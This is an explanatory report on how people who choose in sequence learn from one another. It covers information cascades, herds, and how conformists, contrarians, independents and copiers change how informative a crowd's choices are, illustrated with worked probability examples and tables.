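# Conformists and contrarians in social learning: how following and opposing others changes herding and the use of information

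## How people who choose in sequence learn from one another

Social learning means forming beliefs and making choices after watching what others do. For example, a diner picks the fuller of two unfamiliar restaurants, a surgeon takes up an operation because colleagues perform it, or an employer rejects an applicant because other firms did. Earlier choices can carry information that the newcomer lacks, but they can carry almost none if the people who made them were also copying. Economists have modelled the problem formally since the early 1990s, and probability theorists and statistical physicists have built their own models.

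Much of this theory describes people who care only about being right, but real crowds also contain people who care about following or opposing others. A *conformist* has a taste, rule or reward that makes an action more attractive because others took it, beyond what their choices reveal about the truth. A *contrarian* finds an action less attractive because others took it. An *independent* ignores earlier choices and acts on private evidence alone. A group without any of these people still goes wrong surprisingly often, and how it learns is the baseline for seeing what they change.

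### The standard model

Two papers published in 1992 independently argued that sensible people who learn from each other can all end up repeating a mistake. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) gives the example of 100 people who choose in turn between restaurants A and B. Everyone knows that A is slightly more likely to be the better one, 51 per cent to 49. Each person also has an equally reliable private tip, and 99 of the tips favour B. The one person with a tip for A goes first and picks A. The second person infers that tip, which cancels out her own tip for B, so she relies on the 51 per cent and picks A too. She would have picked A whatever her tip had been, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem, as does everyone after, and all 100 people eat at A.

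Banerjee's formal model instead has a continuum of options, only one of which pays. The version that became standard comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). In its simplest form, there are two equally likely states of the world, "A is better" and "B is better", and one matching action for each. People choose once each, in a fixed order. Everyone sees all the earlier actions and has one private signal, a noisy piece of evidence that nobody else sees. The signals are independent given the state. A correct choice pays everyone 1 and a wrong one pays 0. Everyone reasons correctly about probabilities and knows that the others do, so the population contains no conformists, contrarians or independents.

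Their reasoning is easiest to follow in odds. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then becomes a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability in one state divided by its probability in the other. If signals are right two times in three, a signal for A has probability 2/3 when A is better and 1/3 when B is better. Its ratio is 2, so it doubles the odds that A is better, while a signal for B halves them.

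The same formula applies to actions, but the ratio for an action depends on how the person chose it. If she followed her signal, her action is as informative as the signal and has a ratio of 2. If she would have done the same thing whatever her signal, the ratio is 1 and nobody learns anything by watching her. Conformists and contrarians affect a group's learning almost entirely by changing this ratio.

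### Signals that are right two times in three

The first person has only her signal and follows it. If she picks A, the odds in favour of A are 2 to 1. If the second person's signal also favours A, he picks A. If it favours B, the odds are even and he needs a rule for ties. We assume he follows his own signal, as in Banerjee's model and a recent variant in *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026). The first two actions then reveal the first two signals exactly.

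If both picked A, the odds are 4 to 1. The *public belief*, meaning the probability that someone who saw only the actions would give to A, is 0.8. If the third person draws a signal for B, her odds halve to 2 to 1, a belief of 0.67, and she still picks A. She would also pick A with a signal for A, so her action has a ratio of 1 and the public belief stays at 0.8. The fourth person is then in the same position as the third. This is an *information cascade*, in which actions no longer depend on private signals.

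A cascade settles on the wrong choice with probability 1/5. The first two signals are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and split with probability 4/9. If they split, the odds return to even and the third person starts afresh, so right cascades are four times as likely as wrong ones. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has begun is (4/9)⁵, under 2 per cent.

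The rule for breaking ties affects when a cascade can start. Bikhchandani and colleagues have undecided people toss a coin. This makes the second person's agreement weaker evidence, since he may have held a contrary signal and agreed only because of the toss. Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, have all undecided people take the same fixed action, and in their example a cascade can start with the second person. This can also happen if undecided people copy whoever went before them.

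| What an undecided person does | Public belief in favour of the cascade's action | Chance that the cascade is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follows own signal | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Copies the person before | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Under the last rule, the crowd knows no more than its first member did. Even under the best of the three, it knows very little. If people could see each other's signals, a hundred signals would on average favor the better option by 33, which gives odds of billions to one. A hundred actions in a cascade leave the odds at 4 to 1. Banerjee calls the cause a herd externality. A person who ignores her own evidence to join the crowd does the best she can for herself but deprives everyone after her of that evidence.

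### Herds, cascades and the strength of signals

In this example everyone acts alike as soon as a cascade begins, but Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, argued for distinguishing herds from cascades. A herd is a run in which everyone from some point on takes the same action, whether or not they are ignoring their signals. Each member may have been willing to act differently on strong enough evidence, and perhaps nobody received any. In the 1996 working paper Smith and Sørensen wrote that "cascades might never arise, even though herds must".

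Whether a herd can be wrong depends on how strong private signals can be. Signals are *bounded* if their strength has a limit. In the two-in-three example, no signal can shift the odds by more than a factor of 2, so everyone ignores their own signal once the public odds pass 2 to 1. Signals are *unbounded* if evidence of any strength can occur in either direction, however rarely. Smith and Sørensen show that, with two states and a population with a single shared taste, unbounded signals lead to *complete learning*, meaning that the public belief converges to the truth with probability one and everyone chooses correctly from some point on. With bounded signals, a wrong herd forms with positive probability, unless the initial public belief is so lopsided that nobody ever uses their signal.

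An onlooker who reasons correctly cannot expect her belief to rise or fall on average, because if she did, she should already have changed it. A sequence of beliefs with this property, called a martingale, always settles down, and it can settle only at a belief that further actions would not change. With unbounded signals, some people would still act against any belief short of certainty, and they would do so more often when the belief is wrong, so their actions would keep providing information. The onlooker's belief must therefore approach certainty, and the same mathematics rules out certainty of something false.

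Lecture notes from Ohio State University on *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* work through both cases for an investment. A good project gains 1 and a bad one loses 1, and the two are equally likely at the start. In the unbounded case, each person's signal is a number s between 0 and 1, with density 2s if the project is good and 2(1 − s) if it is bad. Every investment then adds 2 to the public odds on a good project, which go from 1 to 3, 5, 7 and so on. After a hundred investments in a row, they stand at 201 to 1. If the next person declines, that one choice flips the odds to about 2 to 1 against, because everyone knows that only somebody with very strong evidence would have declined at that point.

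In the bounded case, the density of the signal s is 1 if the project is good and 3/2 − s if it is bad, so a single signal cannot move a belief of 0.5 below 0.4 or above 0.67. A run of investments raises the public belief from 0.5 to 0.571, 0.593 and 0.598, approaching 0.6 without reaching it. At 0.6, even the most discouraging signal would not make the next person decline. Below 0.6, some signal still could, so a cascade never starts. A herd still forms. When the project is good, a quarter of histories end with everyone declining, and when it is bad, half end with everyone investing.

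The division between bounded and unbounded signals applies only to models with two states. In *Herding with Multiple States*, Chen (2026) constructs a case with three states and two actions in which the same people with the same signals learn the right action from some starting beliefs and can herd on the wrong one from others. The division also depends on everyone having the same preferences. When Smith and Sørensen let people prefer opposite actions given the same facts, they found that beliefs can stall short of the truth while everyone is still using their signals, which they called confounded learning.

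### Why a long cascade breaks easily

A cascade is *fragile* if one more signal of ordinary strength, made public, could break it. The two-in-three cascade is fragile however long it gets. Suppose a thousand people have picked A and a newspaper then publishes one signal of ordinary strength in favour of B. The public odds on A fall from 4:1 to 2:1. If the next person's own signal also favours B, she is at even odds and follows it. Her action depends on her signal again, so others can learn from it.

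The thousand choices are easy to overturn because 998 of them had a likelihood ratio of 1, so they added no information. Bikhchandani and colleagues write that the new evidence has only to offset the last informative action before the cascade, "even if millions subsequently imitated". Under their coin-toss rule, this evidence can be weaker than an ordinary private signal. The public odds are then 2.5 to 1, and a contrary public report that is right 56 per cent of the time is enough to make the next person consult her own signal.

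The fragility of cascades can be useful, because wrong cascades break as easily as right ones. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' calculations for signals that are right three times in four, a cascade is correct with probability 0.81 if no public news arrives. With an average of one public signal per thousand people, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.86, and with ten such signals the probability is 0.98. Fragility can also lead a crowd to change its behaviour when the better option has not changed. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), describes a crowd that knows there was a one-in-ten chance that the better option was drawn again at random after the hundredth person. The better option changes in 5 per cent of cases, but the crowd's behaviour changes in more than 9 per cent, because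 the possibility of a change sends people back to their noisy private signals.

When people conform because they like company or fear sanctions, each new member makes the crowd harder to break, which is the sharpest difference between these kinds of conformity and conformity by inference. An observer can look for this difference by measuring how much new evidence it takes to change a settled crowd's choice, and whether that amount grows with the crowd's size.

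### Belief, action and speed

A change in a group's membership may improve one measure of its performance while worsening another. Long-run belief accuracy is how close the public belief gets to the truth, and action accuracy is the share of people who choose correctly. In the standard model the two go together, because a person in a settled crowd picks the likelier option and is right exactly as often as the public belief implies. In the two-in-three example, the first two people are right 67 per cent of the time, the next two 74 per cent, the two after that 77 per cent, and late arrivals 80 per cent. The two measures no longer go together when the group includes a few independents, because an independent with such a signal errs one time in three, however late she chooses and however much the onlookers learn from her.

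When signals are unbounded, the group is sure to learn the true state eventually, but it may do so slowly. In *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz measured the speed of learning by the logarithm of the public odds on the true state. If people could see one another's signals, these log-odds would grow in proportion to the number of people. When people see only actions, the log-odds always grow more slowly than that, although for some signal distributions the difference is slight. For normally distributed signals, the textbook case, they grow far more slowly, like the square root of the logarithm of the number of people. By that formula, going from a thousand people to a million raises the log-odds by about 41 per cent, compared with a thousandfold if signals were visible.

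The cause is a milder form of what happens in a cascade. Another person's agreement with the crowd is informative only to the extent that she might have disagreed. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues show that, late in the process, the information each agreement adds is roughly equal to the probability that a person would have received a signal strong enough to dissent if the crowd were wrong. That probability shrinks as the crowd grows more confident, so each further agreement adds less information.

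Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, use a more practical criterion due to Rosenberg and Vieille, under which learning is efficient if the expected total number of wrong choices is finite. Complete learning does not guarantee efficiency. The unbounded investment example falls just on the inefficient side of their dividing line. If the project is bad, the chance that the first *n* people all invest in it is roughly 1/(πn), or about one in three hundred for a hundred people. These chances add up without limit as *n* grows, so the expected number of mistakes is infinite, even though every history ends with everybody choosing correctly. With the same signals, the chance that the first *n* independents would all be wrong is only (1/4)^*n*, but independents would go on making mistakes at the same rate.

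Results like this make the distinction between bounded and unbounded signals less important in practice. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in their survey that no data could show whether extremely strong signals are extremely rare or never occur. For most purposes, a wrong herd that breaks up only after a million people have chosen is no different from one that lasts forever.

### Four reasons to follow or oppose a crowd

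Everyone in the standard model who joins a crowd does so by *inference*, because other people's choices are evidence about which option is better. The third person gets a payoff of 1 if A is better and she picked A, whatever the others chose. If she learned that the two people before her had picked A by tossing coins, their actions would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and she would rely on her own signal alone. Someone who liked being in company would still have a reason to join them. A rational imitator therefore need not have any taste for conformity, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out. Inference can also lead a person away from the majority, if she has reason to think that its choices are poor evidence or that a minority's are better.

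A *taste* for conforming or differing directly changes the payoff from a choice. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' example, people who prefer to conform may take up bell-bottom jeans because others wear them, while those who prefer to differ may drop them for the same reason. Taste in this sense includes practical advantages that depend on how many others make the same choice, such as owning the video format that everyone else owns or avoiding the longer queue.

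A *reward* for following or opposing others comes from someone else. Banerjee contrasts the herd externality with an earlier model by Scharfstein and Stein, in which managers imitate one another because their pay depends on convincing an employer that they are right. Rewards can also encourage people to oppose others. Brandl and colleagues study a planner who subsidises whichever action the record of past choices disfavours, to keep people responsive to their own signals. They call this the contrarian action, and the subsidy makes contrarians of the people offered it. For a broad class of signals under which learning is inefficient without a subsidy, no planner with a finite budget can make it efficient. A planner who can promise unlimited funds can make it efficient while paying out almost nothing, because few people collect the subsidy.

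A person who follows a *fixed rule* does not weigh evidence or payoffs. She might adopt whatever most of her neighbours do, do the opposite, or average their opinions with her own. Models in sociology, anthropology and statistical physics often start from such rules. A rule may have come from good inference in an earlier setting, but it does not change when the choices it responds to stop being informative.

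People often copy earlier choices for several reasons at once, and a record of who chose what is seldom enough to separate them. If two people pick A and a third does the same, she may have inferred that A is better, enjoyed going along with the others, wanted to please her boss, or followed a habit. Laboratory experiments on cascades help somewhat, because the experimenters give each participant a private signal about which option is better and can see when someone acts against it.

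## What copiers, independents and automatic opponents add to the record

An onlooker who cannot tell why people chose as they did has to consider several possible reasons. A diner who walks past a full restaurant into an empty one may know something about the food, or she may just dislike crowds. How far her choice should move the onlooker's belief depends on how common each kind of diner is.

The numbers that follow are an illustrative calculation for a small mixed population. Suppose that signals are right two times in three and that a cascade on option A has begun. A share *r* of people are independents, and a share *c* are automatic opponents, contrarians who always choose against the option that the record favours. The rest are Bayesians, who care only about being right and reason correctly from what they see, so during the cascade they all pick A. Everyone knows *r* and *c*, but nobody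 knows which person is of which kind.

### What one dissent teaches

If the crowd is wrong, two thirds of the independents have a signal for B, so the next person picks B with probability 2*r*/3 + *c*. If the crowd is right, the probability is *r*/3 + *c*. A single dissent therefore has this likelihood ratio in favour of "the crowd is wrong":

(2*r*/3 + *c*) / (*r*/3 + *c*)

With one independent in ten and no opponents, the ratio is 2. Only an independent could have dissented, so a dissent is as informative as a private signal seen directly. If a cascade stands at 4 to 1, one dissent lowers the odds to 2 to 1 and breaks it, as a published signal would.

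Agreement also becomes slightly informative, because the person who agreed might have been an independent, who would have dissented if their signal had been contrary. Each agreement raises the odds on A by about 3.6 per cent. Twenty in a row double them to 8 to 1, and it then takes two dissents to bring them back to 2 to 1. A long unbroken run therefore deserves some of the trust people tend to place in it, unlike a cascade in the standard model.

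If automatic opponents replace a tenth of the population, dissents become much more common, making up 16.7 per cent of choices when the crowd is wrong and 13.3 per cent when it is right, but the ratio between these two rates falls to 1.25. Four dissents in a row would then be barely enough to break a cascade at odds of 4 to 1.

To compare populations, we need the average evidence per person, counting agreements as well as dissents. Evidence adds up conveniently if we take the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, in units called nats. Write *w* for the probability of a dissent when the crowd is wrong and *v* for the probability when it is right. When the crowd is wrong, the expected evidence against it from one person's choice is

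*w* ln(*w*/*v*) + (1 − *w*) ln((1 − *w*)/(1 − *v*))

| Independents | Opponents | Dissents per 100 people, crowd wrong | Dissents per 100 people, crowd right | Likelihood ratio of a dissent | Evidence per person (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 6.7 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.0135 |
| 10% | 10% | 16.7 | 13.3 | 1.25 | 0.0045 |
| 1% | none | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.0013 |
| 1% | 10% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 1.03 | 0.00006 |
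| none | 10% | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

A private signal made public would provide 0.23 nats of information. Matching that takes the choices of about 17 people in the first population and about 51 in the second. In the last population, one person in ten always goes the other way, so the group never looks unanimous, yet observers learn nothing from its record. A visible minority is therefore poor evidence that a group is still learning.

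Opponents make the record less informative by adding noise. In both populations with 10 per cent independents, a wrong crowd produces 3.3 more dissents per hundred people than a right one. Opponents make that difference harder for an onlooker to detect, because they raise the standard deviation of the count from about 2 to about 3.6. They reduce the evidence most when independents are scarce. Without opponents, the evidence per person is roughly proportional to the share of independents, but when opponents far outnumber independents, it is roughly proportional to the square of that share. This is why the same 10 per cent of opponents cuts the evidence to a third in one pair of rows and to less than a twentieth in the pair with fewer independents.

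All of this depends on opponents being anonymous. If everybody knows that a certain critic pans every popular film, they can ignore her. Once onlookers can recognise the opponents, the evidence per person in the second population returns to 0.0135 nats, the same as in the first, because the opponents replaced Bayesians who would have followed the crowd and revealed nothing either. If onlookers can recognise the independents too, the figure rises to 0.023 nats, because they can then treat an independent's agreement as a full signal for A.

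Habitual copiers, who conform by fixed rule, make agreement weaker evidence, whereas automatic opponents weaken dissent. During a cascade nobody can distinguish copiers from Bayesians. Once some dissents have brought the odds back down, the Bayesians start using their signals again and the copiers don't. Suppose that half the population copies the favoured option and half follows its signals. A dissent still shifts the odds against the favoured option by a factor of 2, because copiers never dissent, but an agreement raises the odds on that option by a factor of only 1.25. If the copiers were opponents instead, the factor would be 2 for an agreement and 1.25 for a dissent.

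### How quickly independents should disappear

With any fixed share of independents, the public belief in this population converges to the truth, because every choice carries some evidence and the number of choices is unlimited. But once the crowd is right, a third of the independents and all of the opponents still choose wrongly, so with 10 per cent of each, at most 87 per cent of people choose correctly in the long run. A group that could set its share of independents would want many at the start and few later.

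Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2018), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, worked out the best schedule for a population of Bayesians and independents, with no opponents. Each person draws a ball from an urn that has *a* balls of the majority colour and *b* of the other, puts it back, and publicly guesses which colour is in the majority. Person *t* is an independent (the paper's "revealer") with probability *p*ₜ and otherwise a Bayesian, who follows her own draw in a tie. Later people know these probabilities but not which earlier people were independents.

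Person *t* can err as an independent with a misleading draw or as a Bayesian misled by the record. If draws are right two times in three and person *t* is an independent with probability *p*ₜ, the first kind of error alone has probability *p*ₜ/3. The total chance of error can therefore approach zero only if independents become ever rarer.

They can also become rare too quickly. If the probabilities *p*ₜ have a finite sum, only finitely many independents appear. After the last one, the group returns to the standard model, with a fixed chance of being stuck in a wrong cascade. If *p*ₜ is instead δ/*t* for some small δ, the sum is infinite but grows only logarithmically, so the first *t* people include about δ ln *t* independents. If the first two people and all of those independents draw the wrong colour, everybody up to person *t* guesses wrong. The chance of this shrinks as *t* grows, but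 for small δ more slowly than 1/*t*.

If *p*ₜ = *C*/*t* and *C* is large enough, the record eventually reveals a wrong cascade. The expected number of dissents by time *t* is about (2/3)*C* ln *t* in a wrong cascade and half that in a right one. The chance of confusing the two cases falls as a power of 1/*t*, with an exponent that grows with *C*, but a larger *C* also means more mistakes by independents. *C* is best set so that the chance of confusion falls as fast as 1/*t*. With a smaller *C*, the Bayesians' error falls more slowly than 1/*t*, while a larger *C* uses more independents than necessary.

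This argument also gives the constant. Let *L* = *a*/*b* be the likelihood ratio of a single draw, and let *k* = (*L* − 1)/ln *L*. Peres and colleagues prove that the smallest achievable error at time *t*, for large *t*, is κ/*t*, where

κ = 1 / (1 + *k*(ln *k* − 1))

and that a schedule just above *p*ₜ = κ(*a* + *b*)/(*b**t*), capped at 1, comes as close to it as one likes. For two-in-three signals κ is about 11.6, and independents should appear with probability of about 35/*t*.

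| Accuracy of a signal | Long-run error at time *t* | Probability of an independent at time *t* |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40/*t* | 99/*t* |
| 67% | 11.6/*t* | 35/*t* |
| 75% | 3.7/*t* | 15/*t* |
| 90% | 0.48/*t* | 4.8/*t* |

On the two-in-three schedule, nearly all of the first 35 people are independents. The first thousand people include about 150 independents, and the first million about 390. Person 1,000 has a 3.5 per cent chance of being an independent. The theorem applies to very large *t*, so 11.6/*t* isn't necessarily the exact error rate for a group of a few hundred.

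An error probability of order 1/*t* is much better than a fixed one-in-five chance of a wrong cascade. But under this schedule the expected number of mistakes still grows without limit, by about 27 for each tenfold increase in the number of people, so learning is still inefficient by the criterion that Brandl and colleagues use. Peres and colleagues conjecture that a schedule designed to minimise the total number of mistakes would reduce it by a constant factor, but that the total would still grow logarithmically.

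A fixed share of anonymous opponents would undermine the 35/*t* schedule. When independents are rare and opponents are not, the evidence per person is proportional to the square of the share of independents, as calculated above. The squares of 35/*t* have a finite sum, so the record would hold a limited amount of evidence however long it grew, and a wrong cascade could last forever. In practice that would seldom happen, because so many people use their signals at the start. To rule it out, the share of independents would have to fall no faster than roughly 1/√*t*, and the group would have to accept more of their mistakes. If people could recognise the opponents, they could leave them out of the count and return to a schedule of order 1/*t*.

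### Who pays for independence

Nobody in Peres and colleagues' model chooses to be an independent. The researchers point to laboratory experiments in which many participants put their own draw ahead of the group's record, but a Bayesian who cared about her own payoff would never choose to be independent. She would lose more accuracy the better the group was doing, from 13 percentage points when the public belief is 0.8 to 32 points when it is 0.99.

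Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, proposed that overconfidence leads some people to act on their own information even when following the herd would serve them better. These "entrepreneurs" overestimate the accuracy of their information, and by acting on it they reveal it to everyone after them. They also make more mistakes and, in the model, die more often. The best share of entrepreneurs for the group depends on its size, the accuracy of private information and the degree of overconfidence. The share that evolves in the long run is a compromise between the success of groups that contain entrepreneurs and the poor survival of the entrepreneurs themselves, so it is not simply the share that is best for the group. A reader who doubts that selection between groups is strong enough to explain why overconfidence persists can still accept that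 entrepreneurs help those who come after them.

Only extreme overconfidence gives complete learning, while modest overconfidence postpones the point at which learning stops. As Peres and colleagues describe the model, a modestly overconfident person still gives some weight to earlier choices, while an extremely overconfident one acts on her own signal alone, which makes her an independent. If entrepreneurs treat a two-in-three signal as if it were right eight times in nine, they will use it until the public odds pass 8 to 1, whereas a Bayesian stops at 2 to 1. If people also know who the entrepreneurs are, as Bernardo and Welch assume, the public odds stop moving at 16 to 1. The final cascade is then permanently wrong one time in 17, compared with one in five without entrepreneurs.

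Slight overconfidence can help a group without making the overconfident person less accurate. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which undecided people toss a coin, except that the second person slightly overrates her own signal. When her signal conflicts with the first person's choice, she follows it, whereas a Bayesian would toss a coin. Her chance of being right doesn't change, because the odds were even. But her choice now reveals her signal, so the group avoids the cascades that her coin toss would have started. If each signal is right two times in three, the accuracy of late arrivals rises from 71 to 76 per cent.

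The argument for having some entrepreneurs is stronger than the evidence for what their best share is. Brandl and colleagues describe Bernardo and Welch's results as primarily numerical. Those simulations suggested that, with extreme overconfidence, the best fraction of entrepreneurs shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Peres and colleagues proved a more precise result, that the best number grows with the logarithm of the group's size. They also show that the group doesn't need to know who its independents are.

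### Making people choose before they can look

A planner can also create independents by hiding the record. Sgroi (2000), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, studied forcing some people, now known as guinea pigs, to decide early, both for a planner who cares about everyone and for a firm with something to sell. Sgroi suggests that firms' promotions may be attempts to overcome the herd externality in this way and raise sales. *Enabling Asymptotic Truth Learning in a Social Network* (2024) traces the idea of keeping early choosers from observing one another to Smith's 1991 work.

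Guinea pigs are ordinary Bayesians who have only their own signals to go on. Everyone knows who they are, so each of their choices reveals a full signal to those who choose later. *Multi-Issue Social Learning* (Bahar, Arieli and colleagues, 2016) shows that if signals are right with probability 0.5 + δ and at least 1/(4δ²ε) people choose in isolation, most of them will be right with probability above 1 − ε. For signals that are right two times in three and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 180 guinea pigs. This bound is cautious, and a direct calculation shows that 23 are enough.

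The best number of guinea pigs depends on how many people will come after them. In a group of a thousand, where signals are right two times in three and everyone else copies the majority of the guinea pigs, about 55 guinea pigs give the fewest expected mistakes. They make about 18 mistakes themselves, and the others make five on average, nearly all because of the one-in-190 chance that the majority is wrong. An ordinary cascade would produce about 200 mistakes. Peres and colleagues' schedule would also do worse than guinea pigs here, because its 150 or so independents alone would make about 50. Their schedule is for a sequence with no known end, where any fixed number of guinea pigs leaves some chance of a permanent mistake, but independents who keep turning up will eventually expose it.

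Hiding the record only works if the planner controls the order in which people choose, as some courts do. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, so that junior judges committed themselves before they could defer to senior ones. If the order is random, the people chosen as guinea pigs may arrive too late to be of use. Bahar and colleagues avoid this problem with a network in which a few "celebrities" and everyone else, the "commoners", can see each other's choices, but commoners cannot see other commoners' choices. Most of the first people to choose will be commoners with no celebrity to watch yet, so they act as guinea pigs without being chosen to. Celebrities are no wiser than anyone else, but the first one sees all of these choices and sides with the majority, and later commoners copy her.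 The proof covers very large societies. If signals are right two times in three, its formula requires about 17 million people for 90 per cent to choose correctly. Simulations on more realistic networks, with people who follow a simple majority rule, suggest that much smaller populations also benefit.

### When copying makes a crowd more informative

In the cases so far, people who follow the crowd have at best done no harm to the record. That depends on onlookers seeing the whole record. *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) shows that when people see only the most recent choices, followers can make a herd more informative.

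In this model, people choose one after another between a safe option and a risky one, such as an unfamiliar technology, whose value is either high or low and never changes. Each person knows the true value with probability *p*. Adopting the risky option is cheap for some people, who do it whatever its value. For the others, a share γ of the population, adopting is expensive and worthwhile only if they are confident enough that the value is high. Before choosing, each person sees how many of the last *m* people adopted, but not what those people knew, what adopting cost them, or how long the process has been running.

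People with high costs who don't know the value copy others only because of what they infer from others' choices. They have no taste for company, so they are not conformists in the sense used here. In any equilibrium they adopt only if all of the last *m* people adopted, a pattern Antić and Pei call a herd. The more likely these uninformed people are to join a herd, the better evidence a herd is that the value is high, provided *m* is at least 2 and everyone already knows the risky option exists.

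For example, let *m* = 5, and suppose half the people have high costs and one person in five knows the value. Suppose first that no uninformed high-cost person adopts. If the value is high, 60 per cent of people adopt, and five in a row do so 7.8 per cent of the time. If the value is low, 50 per cent adopt, and five in a row do so 3.1 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio for seeing a herd is therefore about 2.5 in favour of high value.

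Now suppose that they all join. If the value is high, nobody has a reason to break a herd, so once one forms it lasts forever and all later arrivals see it. If the value is low, each new arrival has a 10 per cent chance of being an informed high-cost person, who declines. Herds keep forming and breaking, and people see one 13.9 per cent of the time. People are now 7.2 times as likely to see a herd when the value is high as when it is low. Joining has made herds more than four times as common when the value is low, but almost thirteen times as common when it is high.

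The copiers contribute no knowledge of their own, but they keep the run going long enough for informed people to test it. A person who sees five adoptions in a row can't tell whether the run is five long or five hundred. If others readily join, it is probably long, which means that many informed people have had the chance to break it and haven't. Someone who could see the whole record would know the run's length. With *m* = 1 the effect disappears, because imitation raises the chance of adoption after an adoption by the same amount whether the value is high or low. The ratio in the example stays at 1.2 however many people join.

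If herds are more informative when others join them, one person's willingness to join can depend on whether others join. Suppose that high and low value are initially equally likely and that a high-cost person needs to be 80 per cent sure before adopting, which requires a ratio of 4. If no other uninformed person joins herds, the ratio is 2.5 and she should stay out. If they all do, it is 7.2 and she should join. Both patterns are equilibria, although nobody's payoff depends directly on what anyone else does. Antić and Pei prove that when several equilibria exist for this reason, the one with the most imitation is at least as good as any other for every type of person.

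The effect can reverse when people are unaware of the risky option until they learn its value themselves or see somebody take it. After *m* refusals in a row, only an informed person can start adoption again, so a fresh start is strong evidence. Imitation keeps the option in view and so makes fresh starts rarer. If most people have low costs and few are informed, the loss of this evidence outweighs the gain from longer runs. When *m* = 2, 30 per cent of people have high costs and 1 per cent are informed, the ratio falls from 1.41 if no uninformed high-cost person joins to 1.19 if they all do.

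If some people never adopt, a single refusal is weaker evidence of low value, and uninformed people may join a run that is not quite complete. Their joining still improves the evidence from long enough runs, at least when everyone knows the option exists, but it can weaken the evidence from shorter ones. The result depends more on the assumption that informed people know the value for certain. Antić and Pei extend it to slightly unreliable information, but they guarantee it only when uninformed people need little persuading. In the five-person example, the guarantee covers required ratios up to about 1.2, well below the 4 that made both patterns possible. Above that limit, an informed person who saw a row of refusals might distrust her own good news and decline, and the run would no longer contain the independent judgements that made it worth copying.

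## When people want opposite things from the same facts

So far in this report, good news about an option has made everyone who weighed the evidence more likely to choose it. But the same fact can lead people who want different things to make opposite choices. Smith and Sørensen give the example of a Texas highway that splits into a high road and a low road. Some drivers want to reach Houston, the others want to reach Dallas, and nobody is sure which road leads where. Given a hint that the high road goes to Houston, the Houston drivers take it and the Dallas drivers take the low road.

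Their model keeps the standard set-up, with two states, H and L, but the population contains several preference types. Each person knows her own type and how common every type is, but not which type any earlier person was. The simplest case has two types. Matchers want action 1 in state H and action 2 in state L, and mismatchers want the reverse.

Suppose most drivers are matchers bound for Houston, and most of them have taken the high road. A Dallas driver who trusts their judgement takes the low road. She doesn't mind company, so she isn't a contrarian in the sense used here, even though she looks like one. If she learned that the earlier drivers had tossed coins, she would have no reason to avoid their road. If most drivers were bound for Dallas, she would follow the majority. A driver who disliked choices just for being popular would avoid the busy road in both cases.

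### How opposite responses cancel

Let λ be the share of matchers. At a given public belief, a matcher takes action 1 with probability *m*(H) in state H and *m*(L) in state L, and a mismatcher does so with probabilities *n*(H) and *n*(L). Action 1 is equally likely in both states if

λ [*m*(H) − *m*(L)] = (1 − λ) [*n*(L) − *n*(H)]

If the extra support that matchers give action 1 in state H equals the extra support that mismatchers give it in state L, both actions have a likelihood ratio of 1. The public belief then stops moving, although people of both types still use their signals. Smith and Sørensen call this confounded learning.

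The condition is easiest to see when the two types have the same cutoff in opposite directions. Suppose matchers take action 1 when they think H is at least 50 per cent likely, and mismatchers take it when they think H is at most 50 per cent likely. Given the same signal, the two types always do opposite things, so the two brackets are equal and the condition holds only if λ is one half. In that case it holds at every public belief. Half the people take each action whatever the state, so nobody can learn anything about the state from any action, including the first.

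With any other shares, mirror-image types make actions less informative but do not confound learning. In the earlier investment example, signals are unbounded, and a signal *b* has density 2*b* in state H and 2(1 − *b*) in state L. If 60 per cent of people are matchers, the first person takes action 1 with probability 0.55 in state H and 0.45 in state L. Action 1 is then 1.22 times as likely in state H as in state L, compared with 3 times if everyone were a matcher. The public belief still converges to the truth.

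Mirror-image types are a special case because people who want opposite things usually also differ in how much proof they need. When they do, a wide range of shares of the two types can produce confounding.

### A worked example

This illustrative calculation uses the same signals and the same 60 per cent of matchers, who take action 1 when their posterior belief in H is at least 0.5. The other 40 per cent are mismatchers, who take action 1 when their posterior is at most 0.8, so they switch to action 2 only when they have strong evidence for H.

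| Public belief in H | Share taking action 1 if H is true | Share taking action 1 if L is true | Likelihood ratio of action 1, H to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 57.0% | 42.3% | 1.35 |
| 0.50 | 70.6% | 53.4% | 1.32 |
| 0.789 | 68.0% | 68.0% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 63.2% | 69.4% | 0.91 |

At a public belief of about 0.789, 68 per cent of people take action 1 whether H or L is true. Matchers take it 95.5 per cent of the time if H is true and 62.3 per cent if L is true, a difference of 33 points. For mismatchers the figures are 26.7 and 76.7 per cent, a difference of 50 points in the opposite direction. There are fewer mismatchers, but the public belief is close to their cutoff, so their signals affect their choices more. Weighted by each group's share of the population, both differences are 20 points, so they cancel out.

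Action 1 is evidence for H when the public belief is below 0.789, but it becomes evidence for L above that level. There, the action is more likely to have come from a mismatcher with a signal against H than from a matcher following the public belief.

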